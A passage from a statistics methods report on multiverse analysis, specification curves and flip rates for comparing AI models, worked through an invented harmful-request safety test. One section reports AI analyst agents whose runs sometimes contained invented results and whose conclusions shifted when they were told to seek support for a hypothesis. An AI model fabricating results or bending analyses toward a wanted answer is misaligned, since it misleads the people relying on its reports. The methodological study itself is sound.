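An analyst can reanalyse saved results with little effort, and so can report how much the conclusion changes from one method to another. METR did this informally when it reanalysed its time horizons with other curves, and other fields have developed more systematic ways to do it.

### Multiverse analysis

Researchers choose how to exclude, transform and code their raw data, so the same raw data can produce many data sets for analysis. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) called these data sets a multiverse and proposed analysing all of them. Its example was a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single. The claim rested on one analysis with *p* = .012 (Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2019, *increasing transparency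 through a multiverse analysis (and a few other things)*). Steegen and colleagues reran that analysis on the other data sets that reasonable choices could have produced, and concluded that analysing only one can mislead.

Later users have extended the method to the choice of measure, statistical model and estimation technique. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers in several fields, shows how quickly the number of analyses grows. Three measures, two ways of processing the data, three models and two estimation techniques make 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 analyses.

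The invented safety test from the start of the report sent 90 harassment requests and ten weapons requests five times each. Suppose model A helped once with each of nine harassment requests, once with each of six weapons requests, and twice with each of two other weapons requests. Model B helped all five times with each of nine harassment requests and once with one weapons request. In each category, there was one request that both models helped with.

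1. State the claim and the measure. The claim is that one model helps less with harmful requests, and the measure is A's rate minus B's.
2. List the choices. The analyst can count attempts that draw help, or requests that draw help at least once in five tries. The categories can have weights in proportion to their number of requests or equal weights, or the analyst can take only each model's worse category. For the confidence interval, the unit can be the attempt or the request.
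3. Justify each option, by asking whether a critical reviewer would accept it as the only analysis. Treating attempts as independent fails this test when a model repeats its answers, as B does. That leaves the request as the unit.
4. Exclude incoherent combinations. Options that are acceptable alone can clash, so Short and colleagues advise judging whole analyses as well as single options. A strict rule for removing outliers may be fine in general, for instance, but not in a small sample with a complicated model. The analyst should record each exclusion and the reason for it.
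5. Run everything that remains, and keep a record of the analyses that fail. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, point out that complex methods often fail to produce a result for some combinations of choices, and that published papers rarely mention this.

Six analyses remain in the example.

| What counts | Weighting | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
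| Attempts | By number of requests | 3.8% | 9.2% | −5.4 |
| Attempts | Equal | 11% | 6% | 5 |
| Attempts | Worse category only | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Requests, at least once | By number of requests | 17% | 10% | 7 |
| Requests, at least once | Equal | 45% | 10% | 35 |
| Requests, at least once | Worse category only | 80% | 10% | 70 |

B looks safer in five of the six. A looks safer only if the analyst both counts attempts and lets the 90 harassment requests dominate.

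### The specification curve

A table is enough for six analyses, but a reader needs a plot for hundreds. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), by the three psychologists who coined "researcher degrees of freedom", proposes one. It calls each complete set of choices a specification. An analyst identifies the specifications that are justified, valid and not redundant, displays all their results, and then runs a joint significance test.

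The upper part of the chart shows the estimates from lowest to highest, usually with their confidence intervals. The lower part has a row for each option, with a mark under every estimate that used it. If the marks for one option cluster at one end, that choice has a large effect. In the safety example, the estimates would range from −5.4 to 70, with the marks for counting attempts mostly on the left.

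Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to three findings from two papers and found one robust, one weak and one not robust at all. One of the papers had claimed that hurricanes with feminine names do more damage. Linde and colleagues cite that claim as a finding that didn't hold up.

An analyst can also calculate how much of the variance between results comes from each choice. In the safety example, the choice between attempts and requests accounts for 45% of the variance in A minus B, and the weighting for 40%. The other 15% is interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on the other. Crainic, Yee and Koh did this in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* for language models that stand in for survey respondents. On a question about gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16% of the variance and the choice of model for 6.5%. On two other questions, the choice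 of model accounted for the most variance. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans still had the same direction in 83% to 95% of specifications, so the prompts affected the size of the gap more than its direction.

These shares depend on which options are listed for each choice. Including an extreme option that nobody would use in practice can make that choice look more important than it is.

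### A joint test and its limits

If a quarter of the analyses give a significant difference, the count alone can't show whether chance could produce that many, because all the analyses use the same data and tend to be wrong together. The joint test of Simonsohn and colleagues compares the whole curve with curves from data that contain no effect. For two models and one set of items, a permutation test can produce those curves. The analyst picks a summary of the curve, such as the median difference or the share of analyses that significantly favour one model, and recalculates it from all the analyses after each swap of the models' results.

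Because every analysis is run on the same swapped data, the simulated curves keep the overlap between analyses. The documentation of the R package specr, on R-universe, plots the real curve beside the 2.5th, 50th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated ones. Its example uses ten resamples, enough to illustrate the method but far too few to produce a small *p*-value.

*Specification Curve Analysis*, a guide from Harvard Business School (HBS RCS), explains that the joint result can be significant even when many single analyses are not. That result doesn't show which analyses to believe. When two models are compared, a significant result shows only that they differ in some way. In the safety example, they differ in opposite directions on the two categories. Depending on which analyses are included, those differences could cancel in the median, and the test would then detect no difference.

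Short and colleagues describe newer methods, including one that controls the chance of any false positive across all the analyses, so the analyst can say which analyses remain significant. They also warn that reducing the whole curve to "significant" or "not significant" hides the variation it was meant to show.

### Measures of spread

Most readers will see a sentence or a table row, not a full curve. A few numbers can summarise how much a comparison of two models varies across statistical methods.

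- The range and the median. In the safety example, A minus B runs from −5.4 to 70 points, with a median of 8.5.
- The share of analyses on each side. B has the lower rate in five of six.
- The flip rate, which is the share of analyses that go against the majority direction. If *N*<sub>+</sub> analyses favour one model and *N*<sub>−</sub> the other, out of *N* in total, it is min(*N*<sub>+</sub>, *N*<sub>−</sub>)/*N*. Here it is 1/6, or 0.17. It can't exceed 0.5.
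- Changes at a pass mark. If a model may help with at most 15%, A passes in two analyses and fails in four, while B always passes.

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) defines the flip rate. It also defines a measure for pass marks, the share of pairs of analyses that give different verdicts. If a fraction *p* of *n* analyses give a pass, this measure equals 2*np*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1). For A, 8 of the 15 pairs give different verdicts, or 53%.

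The flip rate ignores the size of the differences. If A leads by 0.1 points in half of the analyses and trails by 20 in the rest, the flip rate is 0.5, the same as for two models that are practically tied. Reports should therefore give the range alongside it. The flip rate also means little with very few analyses, since a 2–2 split among four gives the maximum of 0.5.

An analyst comparing more than two models can calculate a flip rate for each pair. Here is the winner of each pair in the five-task table under five rules for combining tasks.

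| Pair | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median | Mean win rate | Worst task | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | B | A | B | 0.4 |
| A and C | A | A | C | C | A | 0.4 |
| B and C | B | B | C | C | B | 0.4 |

The five rules split 3 to 2 on every pair, so they don't settle any part of the order. Two analysts who picked different rules at random would disagree about any given pair 60% of the time.

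A rank band gives a model's best and worst rank across the analyses. In this table, all three models have a band from first to third. A partial order places one model above another only when the first ranks higher in every analysis, and leaves the other pairs unranked. Here it would leave all three pairs unranked, but on a long leaderboard it might still separate the top models from the bottom ones.

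None of these numbers includes sampling uncertainty, so the confidence interval should appear beside them. For the analysis in the safety table's first row, the interval for A minus B runs from −11.3 to 0.5, far narrower than the range of the six analyses.

When repeated runs can give different results, the analyst also needs to know how much the results vary when the method stays the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge the same 500 pairs of answers under eight sets of instructions, running each set at least twice. Repeating the default instructions moved the overall score by only about a point, but changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. To estimate the effect of new instructions, Yorke therefore subtracted the average rate of change between repeats under the default and new instructions. For example, asking for a verdict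 without reasoning changed 41.6% of outcomes. Repeats changed 21.2% under the default instructions and 5.6% under the new ones, so subtracting their average of 13.4% attributes 28.2 percentage points to the change of instructions.

Rank bands can also widen because results vary between repeated runs. Among 28 models, GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th in three unchanged runs. If an analyst found a band from 7th to 11th across several methods, some or all of it could come from this run-to-run noise.

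### Flip rates in SafetyRepro

Li, Fan and Zhuang calculated flip rates for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Qwen, Mistral and Yi) on five benchmarks related to safety. They varied four things:

- the prompt template (four versions)
- how randomly the model chose its words (three settings)
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five)
- how they read the answer (two ways): a program extracted it from the model's text, or they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability.

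Not every combination is possible, so the grid has 48 settings on each of four benchmarks and 12 on the fifth, for a total of 612 results across three models. The table shows the highest flip rate for any pair of models and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

| Benchmark | Highest flip rate | Orders, of 6 | Flip rate, text only | Flip rate, probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
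| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.44 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 0.35 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| XSTest (needless refusals) | 0.29 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| CrowS-Pairs (social bias) | 0.25 | 3 | – | 0.25 |

On XSTest, each of the six possible orders of the three models appeared under some settings, so someone who wanted a particular order could have found settings that gave it. One of the six appeared only with the setting that made word choice most random.

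This spread reflects changes to the test (the prompt, the randomness and the number of examples) as well as to the analysis. The two ways of reading an answer also measure different things, since the option a model gives the highest probability may not be the one it writes. On TruthfulQA, that difference explains much of the headline figure. When the researchers used only probabilities, all 12 settings gave the same order. The flip rates therefore don't show how often changing the average or significance test would reverse a comparison.

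The models may also have been close to each other. The flip rate counts any lead, however small, and with about 295 questions per benchmark, a lead of a few points could be due to chance. As a partial check, Li, Fan and Zhuang scored three random 80% subsets of TruthfulQA under four settings. The scores typically moved by about 1.5 points, and the order never reversed. But subsets that large share most of their questions, so their scores vary less than scores on fresh sets of questions would.

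The researchers fixed the list of settings before seeing the results, so they couldn't add settings just to produce reversals. After seeing the results, they chose which pairs and pass marks to highlight. They don't claim that the settings are a representative sample of what evaluators do.

### Reanalysing one set of benchmark results

An older study comes closer to isolating the analyst's choices. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, took the results of an earlier comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. The methods had already run on 18 data sets. Nießl and colleagues varied only what an analyst could do next:

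- which data sets to include (all 18, or one of eight subsets, such as those with few patients)
- which of two performance measures to use
- how to fill in results where a method had failed to run (four ways)
- how to combine the data sets (mean, median, mean rank or number of first places).

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four more ranked as high as second. The remaining method, which uses no information about the individual patient, ranked as high as third. Ten methods also came last or nearly last in at least one ranking.

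Few researchers would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated someone who makes one choice at a time, always picking the option that helps a favourite method. Eight methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. For most, this took only one or two changes to the original analysis.

The performance measure and the data sets had the largest effects. With those two fixed, the other choices usually mattered little, although the largest single change came from replacing the mean with the median. Knowing this lets readers focus on how the researchers chose their measure and data.

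However, "almost any rank" describes the extremes. One simple method, which used only ordinary clinical information, came first or second in about half of the rankings. Each subset also contained only eight to ten data sets, so chance differences between data sets probably account for part of the changes in rank.

Studies differ widely in how much their results depend on the choice of method. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) reanalysed a study that one of them had co-written on how automated testing affects code reviews. They found nine decisions with defensible alternatives and ran all 3,072 combinations. Only six reproduced the published results, and each of the nine decisions could change the outcome. Linde and colleagues reran a study of whether countries that trade more with China publish more news about it.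 All 144 combinations gave an effect in the same direction, and most of the intervals excluded zero.

### Many analysts with the same data

A many-analyst study gives several teams the same data and question and compares their results, whereas in a multiverse analysis one team tries to anticipate the choices others might have made. In the best-known many-analyst study, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

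Such studies take months to organise. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human teams with AI agents that planned the analysis, wrote the code and reported a conclusion. They used four language models and three data sets, including the football data. All agents on the same data set received the same hypothesis and estimand, so their disagreement couldn't come from deliberately measuring different quantities. A separate AI auditor checked each run for errors such as invented results, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

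Even the runs that passed produced opposite conclusions. In the data on television news and political views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The differences came from ordinary decisions, such as which variables to control for and whether to pool the survey years.

The researchers also varied the agents' instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible, told others that it was plausible, and encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of agents that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most openly confirmation-seeking instructions than with the most sceptical ones, depending on the data set. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most extreme instructions, compared with about 22% of those with neutral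 or mildly slanted ones, but this reduced the effect without eliminating it.

The auditor was one of the four language models that produced the analyses, so it may have missed the same kinds of errors they did. AI agents may also favour different methods from human analysts. The study is better evidence of how easily a user could obtain a preferred answer than of how much human experts would disagree.

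The researchers also gave agents one human team's written specification and allowed them to depart from it where they saw good reason. Encouragingly, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's original estimate, so a detailed enough description of the analysis had removed most of the disagreement.

### Objections and replies

Readers easily mistake the share of analyses that support a result for the probability that the result is true. B looks safer in five of six analyses, but that doesn't make it 83% likely that B is safer. Likewise, the six successes among Cassee and Feldt's 3,072 analyses don't give the original finding a 0.2% chance of being true. Nobody drew the analyses at random, so Short and colleagues call the spread a set of possibilities and warn against treating the most frequent result as the most likely.

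The shares also change when someone adds methods to the list. Suppose an analyst adds the interquartile mean, which resembles the median and gives the same order (C first, A last), to the five rules in the five-task table. The flip rate for A and B falls from 0.4 to 0.33, and the rates for the other two pairs rise to 0.5, though nobody has learned anything new about the models. A critic could add poor methods to make a sound result look fragile, and a developer could add near-copies of a favourable method.

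One remedy is to state the weights. If the median and the interquartile mean share the weight of one rule, all three flip rates return to 0.4. Another is to fix the list before seeing the results. Short and colleagues recommend preregistering both the analyses and the reasons for including them, because researchers can otherwise drop inconvenient analyses. Analysts often know the existing scores on a public benchmark, but a developer can still commit to a list before testing a new model. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses to explore the impact* (2025) proposes asking many researchers for options, so that no single team controls the list.

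Researchers may find it hard to agree on the list of analyses. In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman sees no reason to expect them to agree more easily on a whole set than on one. In a paper with Julia Rohrer and Andrew Gelman, Hullman argues that a multiverse is useful for reflection and criticism. It won't persuade anyone who rejects the list, and it can't support a firm conclusion if the analyses estimate different things.

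That last problem affects both examples here. The six analyses of harmful requests mix the chance that one attempt succeeds with the chance that at least one of five does, so their median of 8.5 points is not an estimate of anything. The five rules for combining tasks also measure different things, so the results from the other four are irrelevant to a user who needs the arithmetic mean.

The analyst can therefore group the analyses by estimand and report the spread within each group. Del Giudice and Gangestad suggest including only analyses that are equivalent for the purpose, and Short and colleagues give an example of two defensible analyses that are not equivalent. In a memory test, the share of correct answers measures overall performance, while another common score corrects for a person's tendency to say yes.

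Mixing estimands makes sense when the claim being tested is vague. If a leaderboard lists a model as "the best" without a stated criterion, a flip rate of 0.4 across five rules shows that the claim has no fixed meaning. It would be wrong to present the same number as uncertainty about which model gets the most answers right.

A long list of analyses may also lead readers to dismiss a sound result because one analysis disagrees. This is a real problem when some of the methods are plainly worse. After 30 successes in 30 trials, for example, the normal interval has zero width, and its common use is no reason to report it beside the Wilson interval. The best protection is to name one primary analysis, justify it for the stated purpose, and present the others as checks. Linde and colleagues recommend a small, preregistered set of the most important alternatives, partly because large sets take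 a lot of resources to run. Readers can then give the primary result its due weight and look for a specific reason when a check disagrees.

### A model report

Here is a completed report for the invented safety test. It assumes that the evaluator wrote the plan before testing the models.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which model helps less often with harmful requests, if harassment and weapons matter equally? |
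| Estimand | The chance that one attempt draws help, averaged over the two categories, for requests like those in the test |
| Data | 90 harassment and 10 weapons requests, five attempts each on both models, no missing results |
| Primary analysis | Average within each request, then within each category, then across categories; paired *t* interval with the request as the unit |
| Result | A 11%, B 6%, difference 5 points (95% interval: −1 to 11) |
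| By category | Harassment: B higher by 8 points (2 to 14). Weapons: A higher by 18 points (7 to 29) |
| Checks, same estimand family | Rates per attempt with two other weightings: A minus B from −5.4 to 10 points; B lower in two of three analyses; flip rate 0.33 |
| Checks, repeated attempts | Requests that draw help at least once in five tries, three weightings: A minus B from 7 to 70 points; B lower in all three; flip rate 0 |
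| Where the verdict changes | Per attempt, B is lower if weapons get more than 31% of the weight |
| Pass mark of 15% | A passes in two of six analyses, B in all six |
| Excluded analyses | Intervals that treat attempts as independent, because models often repeat the same answer |
| Not varied | Prompts, harness and judge |
| Changes to the plan | None |
| Conclusion | A helps more with weapons requests and B with harassment requests. The primary analysis doesn't establish which helps less overall |

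The 31% is the weight on weapons at which the two category differences cancel. If that weight is *w*, A minus B is 18*w* − 8(1 − *w*), which is zero when *w* = 8/26. A reader who cares mainly about weapons can use this figure without asking the evaluator to rerun anything.

The conclusion is more cautious and more useful than "B looks safer in five of six analyses". The interval for the overall difference includes zero, while the intervals for both categories exclude it. The weapons result comes from only ten requests, so an evaluator with time for more testing should add weapons requests first.

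### Releasing item-level data

The evaluator should also release the table of raw results and the code for the published analyses, so that readers can investigate questions the report doesn't answer. The table should have one row per attempt, with the item's identifier and category, the model version, the run, the settings, the judge's version and the score. It should include failed and missing runs, because dropping them is an analysis choice.

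For dangerous requests, or questions that developers might train on, the evaluator can publish the identifiers and scores but keep the text private. Other analysts can then test every choice of average, weight or interval, but they can't check whether the judge graded the answers correctly. Trusted reviewers with access to the text could check the grading.

Summary tables rarely contain enough to replace these rows. Nießl and colleagues could compare four ways of handling failed runs only because they had the results of individual runs. In the safety example, the summary table from the start of the report is enough to calculate four of the six comparisons. The other two require knowing which requests got help at least once in each category. Calculating any interval that uses the request as the unit requires the results for each request.
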